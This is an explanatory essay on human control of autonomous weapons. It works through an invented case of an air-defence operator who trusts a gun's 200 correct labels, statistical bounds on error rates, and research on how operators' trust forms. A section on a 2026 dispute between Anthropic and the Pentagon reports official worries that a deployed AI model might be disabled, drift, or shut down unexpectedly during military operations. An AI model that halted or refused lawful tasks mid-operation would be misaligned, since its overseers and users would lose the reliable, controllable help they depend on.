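# Human control of autonomous weapons when operators rely on past reliability

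## What human control of an autonomous weapon means

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and shells, usually under an operator's supervision. Since 2013, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much control that operator must keep, and the most widely accepted term for it is "meaningful human control". A weapon's reliability can weaken this control, because people who have watched a machine succeed many times tend to check it less. An operator who has stopped checking may still be able to intervene but have little control over what the weapon does.

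In an invented case, a sergeant supervises an air-defence gun at a base. Over two months, she has watched its software correctly label 200 objects as hostile drones. The 201st object appears at dusk, on a heading that none of the others took. The software labels it hostile, and the gun will fire in nine seconds unless she presses a hold key. She could look at the camera picture, compare the track with the list of friendly flights or ring the control tower, but she hardly has time for all three. She remembers the 200 correct labels and doesn't press the key, so the gun fires at what turns out to be an air ambulance.

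A trained person was present and had the power to stop the shot. Did she control the weapon?

### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

The sergeant's gun is autonomous even though she has a hold key. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same test. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes weapons that apply force when sensor readings, such as heat, shape or speed, match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person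 who activates the weapon may know the profile and the area, but doesn't need to know which object will match. A weapon can work this way without artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, though the American directive excludes mines.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense also allows such a weapon to find and track possible targets, identify them, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and home in on the target. The sergeant's gun would become semi-autonomous if it did not fire until she pressed an "engage" key, even with the same radar, software and nine seconds. Much then depends on what counts as "selected by an operator" when the software has found and identified the object before she sees it.

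The boundary is unclear in other cases too. A specific group means, for example, one particular formation of tanks, while a model of tank is too broad. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the law and policy site Just Security, describes a brigade sending a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group, or whether that would break the link to the human choice.

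A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. It does not fire weapons, and the ICRC does not classify it as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC also excludes a weapon that uses the software's output when a human makes the decision.

Evidence about decision-support systems still bears on autonomous weapons because the person's task is so similar. An officer with a recommended target and a sergeant with a labelled track both have to judge a machine's conclusion, often in little time, and both remember how earlier conclusions turned out. But when software only recommends, nothing happens until somebody acts, so a distracted officer delays a strike, whereas the sergeant's gun can fire while its supervisor is distracted. If people approve recommendations without proper scrutiny, we would expect supervisors who can allow a strike by doing nothing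 to miss at least as many errors. This is an inference, and differences in pace and training could make it wrong.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers often describe the operator's role in relation to a decision "loop". An operator *in* the loop must act before the weapon can engage, while an operator *on* the loop watches and can stop an engagement that would otherwise go ahead. Just Security roughly matches these roles to the US categories of semi-autonomous and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

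Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts that operator in the loop. The label therefore depends on how a force sets up and runs a weapon as well as on what the machine could do alone. A force that grew confident in such a drone could perhaps move its operators from "in" to "on" the loop without buying a new drone.

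The usual example of the second is the close-in weapon system, such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles in their last seconds of flight. According to the ICRC, supervisors of these systems can cancel or suspend an attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, counts at least 30 countries with supervised defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft that may arrive too fast for a person to respond. People control such a system by setting its rules of engagement, deciding when to activate it and turning it off when circumstances change, rather than by pressing a button for each target.

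Some weapons need no operator after launch. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly detect, select and engage targets without an operator. The point of use is the period from activation to the end of the engagement in which an operator can still approve, stop or alter it. For these weapons, that period is little longer than the launch.

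### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control", as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, acknowledged in 2014. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. Its later *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for diplomats at the UN treaty body that discusses these weapons, explained what "meaningful" meant. Being in or on the loop was not enough, because someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, is in the loop but has no meaningful control.

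It is easier to agree that the person with the light is not enough than to agree on what to require instead. In Horowitz and Scharre's summary, Article 36 asked in 2013 for adequate information (about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target and the weapon's effects), a positive human act to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another non-governmental group, asked for more in 2014. It wanted the commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness", time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly.

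Horowitz and Scharre thought this standard had hardly ever been met in war. Commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and a rock can't be recalled once thrown. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has perhaps seconds to decide and only sensor data to go on. They still count that pilot as in control, because the pilot combines the data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. Their own standard requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a weapon whose design and testing, together with the operators' training, make control effective.

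They also describe a disagreement about the phrase's purpose. Some people treat it as a guide to complying with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm to civilians proportionate and take precautions. Others treat it as an extra requirement, which a weapon could fail even if all its strikes were lawful. On the first view, the sergeant's 200 correct engagements are decent evidence that the gun's use was acceptable, but on the second they don't settle the question.

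One worry behind the extra requirement is that nobody may be responsible for a machine's mistake. In the 2003 Iraq War, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots, which Horowitz and Scharre cite as a real example of a weapon hitting targets its human controllers had not intended.

By 2016 the phrase "meaningful human control" had spread beyond its inventors. Human Rights Watch (2016) applied it to the selection and engagement of targets, the "critical functions" of a weapon, while *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), a paper for Article 36, observed that different actors were using it in different ways. Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff then tried to make it more specific in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The paper starts from two premises: most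 people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not substantive control. From these it derives four elements: the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; a person should act in time and be able to intervene in time; and someone should be accountable. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, still urges states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

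The United States prefers a different formula. Its directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has not officially defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the weapon's operating environment. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive in June 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026).

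The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof compared the competing labels in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, and argued that most of the disputes are at the margins. British doctrine combines the two formulas. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes the defence ministry's wording as "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". One difference matters for the sergeant's case. Article 36 attached control to each individual attack, while the American wording leaves room for a commander to exercise judgement earlier, by choosing where the gun stands, setting its rules and switching it on. On that reading, her neglect of the 201st track need not mean that human judgement was missing, provided somebody with authority had judged well when the gun was switched on.

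### The conditions most versions share

Five conditions recur in definitions of human control, whatever term is used. The operator needs information about the specific target and its surroundings, an understanding of how the weapon works and where it fails, time to think, and the power to intervene. Someone must also be accountable for the result. Sources agree only loosely on these conditions. Horowitz and Scharre set no minimum time and reject any general duty to be able to recall a weapon after launch, whereas the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted operators to have both time to think and the ability to recall the weapon.

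On paper, the sergeant does fairly well. She has a hold key, her name is on the duty roster, and she knows the gun, at least from experience. Nine seconds is short, but fighter pilots also work with seconds. Her weak point is information, because she used neither the camera picture nor the flight list, though both were within reach. The person in Article 36's example has only a light, while she also remembers what the light meant on 200 earlier occasions. She therefore knows more than that person, but what she remembers is all about the gun and not about the object that was approaching at dusk.

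Relying on others does not necessarily destroy control. Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot on a routine mission to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs, at night, in cloud and heavy rain. The pilot typically never sees the target, and does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis during the flight. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs and the pilot presses the switch, trusting superiors, the computer and the bombs' guidance. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern forces is spread across many people, and that asking only about the pilot may be the wrong question.

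That is a fair warning against focusing too narrowly on the operator, but the F-16 case differs from the sergeant's in one respect. The pilot relied on intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander who had examined that very compound before take-off. Nobody else has examined the 201st track, so if the sergeant does not examine it, no human does.

### Trust, reliance and two ways of failing to check

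*Reliability* is the share of cases in which the gun does what it should under stated conditions. The *record* is what people know of its past performance from tests, training or combat, in this case 200 out of 200. *Trust* is the sergeant's expectation that the gun will perform well when she cannot be sure. *Reliance* is acting on the gun's output or letting that output stand. An operator may distrust a gun and still rely on it because the missiles are already on their way or because her commander has told her to.

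*Calibration* is the match between the operator's trust and the gun's reliability in the conditions at hand. If all 200 drones came from the sea in daylight, her trust may match the gun's reliability very well at noon but badly at dusk, and she would feel no difference.

Two failures matter most here, and people often confuse them. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of a system because one expects it to work. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system even against contrary evidence. The sergeant was complacent if she never glanced at the camera because the gun had always been right. If she looked, saw a red cross on the helicopter's side and decided that the gun must be right, she showed automation bias. The air ambulance is shot down in both cases, but the remedies may differ, because a sharper camera picture doesn't help an operator who doesn't look at it.

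In 2016, Roff and Moyes described most parts of the problem. They list reliability among the things that strengthen human control. They also name a source's past reliability as one ground for confidence in information, and warn that over-confidence in systems can produce bias. Together, these points imply that a good record gives an operator a reason to rely on a weapon but also weakens the operator's checking, even when that reason is sound.

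A drop in the share of errors that an operator catches can cancel out an improvement in a weapon's reliability. Suppose a gun misidentifies 50 of every 1,000 objects and a wary operator catches 40 of the mistakes, so ten get through. Engineers then improve the gun until it misidentifies only 10 in 1,000, but the operator, impressed, stops checking, so ten still get through. If *r* is the gun's reliability and *c* is the share of its errors that the operator catches, an error gets through in (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) of cases, leaving aside the correct engagements that she stops by mistake.

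A gun that errs once in 1,000 times can do less harm with nobody checking it than a less reliable gun does with a wary operator, which is a serious argument for relying on good machines. But all of that safety comes from the gun. An operator who has stopped checking would not prevent the one error, even if she had the training, a hold key and nine seconds to press it.

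## What past reliability shows about the next engagement

The sergeant has watched her gun label 200 objects correctly. A short calculation can estimate from this record how likely the gun is to label the 201st correctly, but it assumes that the 200 were a fair sample of what the gun will encounter next. In war, that assumption can fail in many ways, and the estimate can then be badly wrong.

### The rule of three

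Suppose the gun gets a share *p* of its engagements wrong, and each engagement is independent of the others, like throws of a die. The chance that it gets one right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets *n* right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record can't rule out every error rate above zero, but it does make high ones implausible. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

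(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the "rule of three," under which the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. The sergeant's 200 engagements give a bound of 1.5%, and 300 would give 1%. A direct calculation supports the 1% figure, since a gun that gets one engagement in 100 wrong has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of getting 300 in a row right.

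Even a 1% error rate produces many errors at the pace of a modern air campaign. AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy as saying that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. He was talking about software that helps to generate targets, not autonomous weapons, but the number gives a realistic scale. A record of 300 faultless engagements is compatible with a 1% error rate, which would mean ten errors a day at that pace.

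| Faultless engagements | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day at that rate, with 1,000 engagements a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

The true error rate may be far below this upper bound. To estimate it, one can start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the record. After *n* successes and no failures, the estimated chance that the next engagement goes wrong is 1/(*n* + 2). For the sergeant that is 1 in 202, or about half a per cent. So if the 201st object had been just like the others, relying on the gun for that one shot would have been fairly reasonable. But the same method gives only about even odds that the next 200 engagements would all go right.

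### Failures too rare to find by testing

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same result for running time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failure, it has roughly a 50% chance of lasting another *t* hours. They were writing about systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to support that figure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous running for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines.

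Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and found none. They considered models that project future reliability from the falling rate at which testers discover bugs, but these still required far too much testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions would outvote one version's mistake. The calculated reliability of such a system is excellent if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can safely assume they do.

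Weapons aren't held to a standard of one failure in a billion, but showing that an error rate is below even one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 engagements without a failure. That is impractical with live aircraft but easy in simulation. The estimate would then be only as good as the simulator. If simulated helicopters don't appear on radar as real ones do at dusk, running another million simulations won't correct it.

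Searching the code for faults also has limits. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave 2,000 errors. NASA got the space shuttle's errors down to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers worked through it by hand. Most of the errors in the F-35's code would presumably be harmless, but a clean test record can't show which ones aren't.

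### New conditions and new kinds of target

The rule of three assumes that the next engagement comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. The 201st object arrived at dusk and on a new heading, but more importantly, it was a helicopter. All 200 earlier objects were hostile drones, so the gun was right every time it labelled something hostile, but a device that labelled *everything* hostile would have had the same record. The sergeant needed to know how often the gun recognises a harmless aircraft as harmless. She had seen no trials of that, and the formula gives no bound when *n* is zero.

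A better record would list the harmless aircraft that the gun correctly left alone, and would break down every result by light, weather, direction and type of object. However, each division shrinks the sample. If 300 faultless engagements are split evenly between three kinds of light and five directions of approach, each combination has only 20, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. Engineers can avoid some of this division if they know which conditions matter, but they have to learn that from how the gun works rather than from counting results. If dusk makes no difference to a radar, for example, they can combine day and evening results.

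Sometimes nobody thinks to list the condition that causes a failure. Scharre writes that when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed how crossing the line would affect the software.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that even a strong reliability framework can't fully guarantee how such weapons will perform in operations. It attributes this to unpredictable interactions between subsystems and to unexpected situations, and describes AI systems as "brittle" when a task differs even slightly from the one they were designed for. The studies date from 2013 to 2023, so the review's low assessment of machine vision is probably out of date, but a newer classifier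 with better average performance still has no track record in conditions where it hasn't been tried.

### Wood's argument that reliability includes the user

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood thinks that the question "how reliable is this weapon?" has no answer as it stands. He starts with a rifle and the simplest measure of its reliability, how often it jams. It may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, but jam more in a temperate forest, more again in a swamp and most of all in a sandy desert. A rifle that was working well an hour earlier can become unreliable in a sandstorm. A specialised weapon may be less reliable on average than a general-purpose one and still be the better choice in the place it was built for.

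Wood then argues that reliability also depends on the user. A trained marine in the desert clears sand from the breach and may get better results than a random person with the same rifle in a laboratory. An autonomous weapon needs a larger crew to maintain it, load it, fix its software and counter enemy jamming, and each person's work affects how well it performs. Wood therefore thinks the sensible question is whether a system is reliable for a particular task when a particular user employs it. A laboratory figure describes a different user in a different place, so it doesn't by itself show how reliable the system will be in the field.

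Wood illustrates his point about responsibility with anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio emissions. Such a missile generally locks on to the strongest source in its field of view and cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it destroys the civilian one, Wood says, it has behaved as predictably as ever, and the people who fired it where civilian transmitters were operating are at fault.

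Wood seems to go too far in concluding that reliability itself depends on the user. He reasons that a reliable system must be predictable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting. But the gun would have misidentified that helicopter at dusk whether or not the person beside it could have predicted the mistake. A knowledgeable user can keep the gun away from situations it handles badly, or step in when one arises. That is enough to support Wood's practical conclusion, and it also counts against blanket claims that autonomous weapons are reliable or unreliable. Wood mainly uses his argument to answer critics who call these weapons too unreliable to be lawful, but it applies equally to a manufacturer's claim that a weapon is "99% reliable".

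It also changes how to read the sergeant's record. Suppose that in the first month she checked the camera every time, and twice held fire until the software corrected itself. The log might still show 200 correct engagements, but they would be the combined result of the gun and her checks. Once she stops checking, she is using the gun differently, and the record no longer shows how well the two perform together. To see how the gun performs alone, the force would have to log each label before she acts on it and count the two times she held fire as errors by the gun.

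### An enemy who chooses the next case

An enemy who has lost 200 drones to the same gun has every reason to send the 201st differently, so the next engagement, unlike the next roll of a die, can depend on the earlier ones. Scharre lists three methods an enemy could use: breaking into the system, feeding it false data, and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting its predictable behavior. If the gun never fires on anything that follows the hospital's flight path, the enemy can send drones along it. A cleverer enemy might cause the gun to shoot down friendly aircraft.

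Image classifiers can fail in ways that no person would foresee. Scharre describes a 2015 study that tested neural networks, programs that learn from large sets of examples, on patterns that look like static or wavy lines to people. The networks identified the patterns as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Such patterns would almost never turn up by chance, so a long record of ordinary use would not show how a classifier responds to them. An opponent who finds one can use it repeatedly.

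Past error rates don't account for what the enemy has learned since, and the failure rate now depends on that. It helps to have skilled people try to fool the gun before the enemy does, though if they fail, the enemy may still succeed. It also helps to give the last week's engagements more weight than last year's. News that the enemy has changed tactics should probably count for more than either.

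### Software updates

A new version of the gun's software might treat any of the 200 earlier tracks differently, so strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by the American AI company Anthropic, describes an extreme version of this. Anthropic can't update its Claude models like conventional software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test and evaluate the new model before it is used operationally. A deployed model stays as it is and doesn't degrade on its own.

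A force can keep some of the old record's value as evidence by running saved sensor data from past engagements through the new software. A person can then review the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This takes little effort and catches many new faults, but it only covers situations that have already come up. The old cases are also a weaker test if the developers used them to train or adjust the new version.

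### Failures that repeat across identical units

A force with 50 such guns can collect 10,000 engagements much faster than a force with one. Pooling the results is legitimate if the guns run the same software, and it gives a far tighter bound on the average error rate. But the average doesn't show whether errors will occur together. As Scharre points out, a flaw in one gun's software is likely to exist in all 50. The condition that triggers it may therefore trigger it in every gun at once, just as all eight F-22s lost their computers on the same flight.

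Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do before anyone corrects them. In the worst case, each would keep firing at the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Two forces with the same error rate can face very different risks if one force's weapons make occasional, unrelated errors and the other's share a fault that makes them all fail under the same conditions. A second gun of the same model is no use for checking the first, because it would have the same fault. A different kind of sensor is a better check, but Butler and Finelli's doubts about separately written software apply here too, because different designers can make the same mistake.

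Engagements can also resemble each other too closely to count separately. If the 300 drones came in six raids of 50 near-identical aircraft on the same route, the force has observed only six distinct situations. If nothing went wrong in any of the six raids, the 95% upper bound on the share of raids in which something goes wrong is about 39%. (This figure comes from the full equation because the rule of three is too rough for such a small number.) To choose the right bound, the force must know how many distinct situations the record contains and which software version each gun was running.

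### Errors that nobody discovers

In practice, a "faultless" record means only that nobody found any errors. The sergeant's drones fall near the base, where a patrol can inspect the wreckage. After a strike far behind enemy lines, the operator may see only an explosion. If nobody checks who was hit, the engagement is usually recorded as a success.

The correction is simple if one knows the chance *d* that investigators discover an error. A clean record limits only the rate of discovered errors to 3/*n*, so the bound on the rate of all errors is 3/(*nd*). With 300 engagements and a one-in-five chance of discovering each error, the bound rises from 1% to 5%, which would allow up to 50 errors a day at 1,000 engagements a day.

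Few forces will know *d*, so it is better to draw a random sample of engagements and investigate each one thoroughly, using evidence that didn't come from the weapon. If all 60 in a sample prove correct, the bound is about 5%, whatever the total number of strikes. The sample has to be random because investigators who go only where it is safe may miss the places where the weapon does worst. Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct, and any sampled figure depends on that decision, including the one reported for Lavender, Israel's target-recommendation software.

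### The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly over what a good record proves about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for anything lawful. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that take people out of selecting and engaging targets entirely. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He added that the Pentagon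 had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit in March, said that the company had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and had no confidence that it would work reliably or safely there. The lack of tests doesn't prove that Claude would do badly, but it means that *n* in the rule of three was zero and Anthropic had no error rate to offer. Anthropic did know how its models fail at other tasks, and Amodei had told the Pentagon in January that the restrictions came from this knowledge.

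According to the district court's order, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over the restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities". But this praise was for other kinds of work, such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. If Wood is right, success at that work doesn't by itself show that Claude would be reliable at choosing whom to attack.

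The Pentagon's main answer was that the necessary reliability depends on the risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, gave the example on a podcast of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, while an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base where soldiers are sleeping. Anthropic had offered exceptions for some of his scenarios, but Michael said he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years.

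He is right that a weapon with little to hit by mistake can be allowed a higher error rate, which is why the missile example is strong. The laser example is weaker because the laser is very similar to the sergeant's gun. It looks safe as long as everything in the sky above the base is a drone. Only tests with harmless aircraft could establish whether it would fire on an air ambulance.

The Pentagon also worried about another kind of unreliability. Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner", and he warned in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, or that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. In August, the district court found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully by designating the company a security risk. In September, an appeals court in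 Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

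Anthropic was mostly worried about a weapon that attacks the wrong target, and the Pentagon about one that fails to act when ordered. A good test would count these failures separately, because reducing one can increase the other. If engineers make the sergeant's gun hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, it will fire on fewer helicopters and let more drones through, but a single reliability figure could stay the same.

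## How experience with a system becomes trust

The sergeant came to trust her gun by watching it work for two months, not by calculating an upper bound on its error rate. Psychologists have studied that process for more than three decades, mostly with simulated factories and picture puzzles rather than weapons. Their results suggest that trust follows a machine's record only loosely, because people give extra weight to recent results and visible failures, and often trust a machine because someone else told them it was reliable.

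### The pasteurisation experiments

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant, in an experiment described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021). Each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each automatically or by hand. Participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

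Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write it as:

Trust(*t*) = φ₁ Trust(*t* − 1) + *A*₁ Performance(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂ Performance(*t* − 1) + *A*₂ Fault(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃ Fault(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

*t* is the trial number, and φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. Performance is the plant's output. *A*₁ is the weight on the current output, and φ₂ adjusts that weight for the output one trial earlier. Fault measures the malfunction. Its weight, *A*₂, is negative because faults lower trust, and φ₃ adjusts that weight for a fault one trial earlier. The last term, *a*(*t*), is the part of trust that the other terms don't account for.

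Suppose that φ₁ is 0.8 (an invented figure) and that a single fault lowers trust by four points. If we leave out the φ₃ term, trust is still 3.2 points below its earlier level after one trial, 1.3 points after five and 0.4 points after ten. This fits the experiments reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), in which the effect of a fault spread over several trials.

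In this equation, with a steady output *P* and no faults, trust settles at *A*₁(1 + φ₂)*P*/(1 − φ₁). If φ₁ is 0.8, each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap to that level, so 20 trials close about 99% of it. On these numbers the sergeant would trust her gun almost as much after 20 correct labels, in the first week, as after 200. But the longer record is much stronger evidence of reliability, since the 95% upper bound on the error rate falls from about 14% after 20 correct labels to 1.5% after 200. Yang and colleagues also list this levelling-off among the regular properties of trust, finding that an average person's trust in the same machine stabilises with repeated use.

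The equation goes back only one trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising (1998) that adding earlier trials had not improved its fit, as they report in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, written for the US Air Force. Older events still count, but only through their effect on trust in the previous trial.

### Failures count for more than successes

Yang and colleagues studied how single successes and failures affected the trust of 75 participants. Each participant saw 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials of picking which of two pictures had been among them. In each trial, the participant made an initial choice, saw a computer's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether it was right and rated the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than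 a right one raised it.

Participants' trust in the computer also fell less after a wrong recommendation if they had rejected it and got the right answer anyway. This is a bad way to learn about a weapon. If the sergeant holds fire on a wrong label, the error is as informative about the gun as it would have been if she had fired and destroyed a helicopter, but she would probably lose less trust in the gun because nobody was hurt. She would still lose some if she behaved like the operators in the experiments that *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes, whose trust fell after temporary errors with no lasting consequences.

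By the simple estimate used for the sergeant's record, one failure after 200 successes should lower trust in the gun from 99.5% (201/202) to 99.0% (201/203). Yang and others have modelled trust in a related way, as a Beta distribution, the standard curve for an unknown proportion. Such a model can give failures extra weight. If a person counts one failure as 20, trust falls from 99.5% to 90.5% and returns to 99% only after nearly 1,900 more successes. After only two successes, the same failure would lower trust from 75% to 12.5%.

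Lee and Moray's equation predicts faster recovery. A fault lowers trust by the same amount whenever it occurs, and the effect wears off within a dozen or so trials if φ₁ is around 0.8. The pasteurisation results fit this better than a loss that takes 1,900 successes to repair, but those operators were running a simulated plant, so its faults harmed no one. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a more flexible model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can fall by one rule and recover by another. It is not known how quickly operators would regain trust in a weapon that had killed the wrong people.

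Recovery probably also depends on whether people know what went wrong. Lee and Moray's participants got no explanation for the pump faults, so they could judge the pump only by its performance. If a technician tells the sergeant that a damaged cable caused a wrong label, and replaces the cable, the sergeant has a reason to trust the gun again at once, but it's a good reason only if the cable was the real cause.

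### Why people trust poor but predictable systems

In the pasteurisation equation, Performance is the output of the whole plant, including the operator's contribution. An operator who learns that a pump runs slow can compensate by hand and keep the output up, so trust can rise even though the pump has not improved. The fault terms can have a similar effect. If φ₃ is negative, a fault that continues from the previous trial reduces trust less than a new one does.

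Predictability seems to matter in its own right, but whether trust in machines begins with it is unsettled. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, describes a theory that trust between people begins with predictability, followed by dependability and finally faith. A 1996 study with another simulated pasteuriser found the opposite order for machines, with faith first. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated that study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was no longer the best predictor of overall trust.

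*Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) goes further and describes trust as a sense of "virtual control". A driver who can predict how the car will respond feels in charge of the car as well as the steering wheel, and something similar may happen with robots. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. If it's right, it explains why the sergeant might sincerely report that she was in control. The gun did what she expected for 200 engagements, but a device that labelled everything hostile would have done the same.

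An operator can sensibly trust a poor system if she knows when it fails. If a sergeant knows that her gun mistakes gulls for drones at dawn, she can hold fire at dawn and rely on it for the rest of the day. She may be safer with it than with a better gun whose weaknesses nobody has found.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See warn that trust that exceeds what a machine can do may lead to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

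They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the gun's reliability fell from 99% to 80% and the sergeant's trust barely moved, her trust would have poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. She could trust the radar to find objects but doubt the software that labels them, or trust both at noon but neither at dusk. The sergeant's main problem is specificity, because she trusts every part of the gun equally at all hours.

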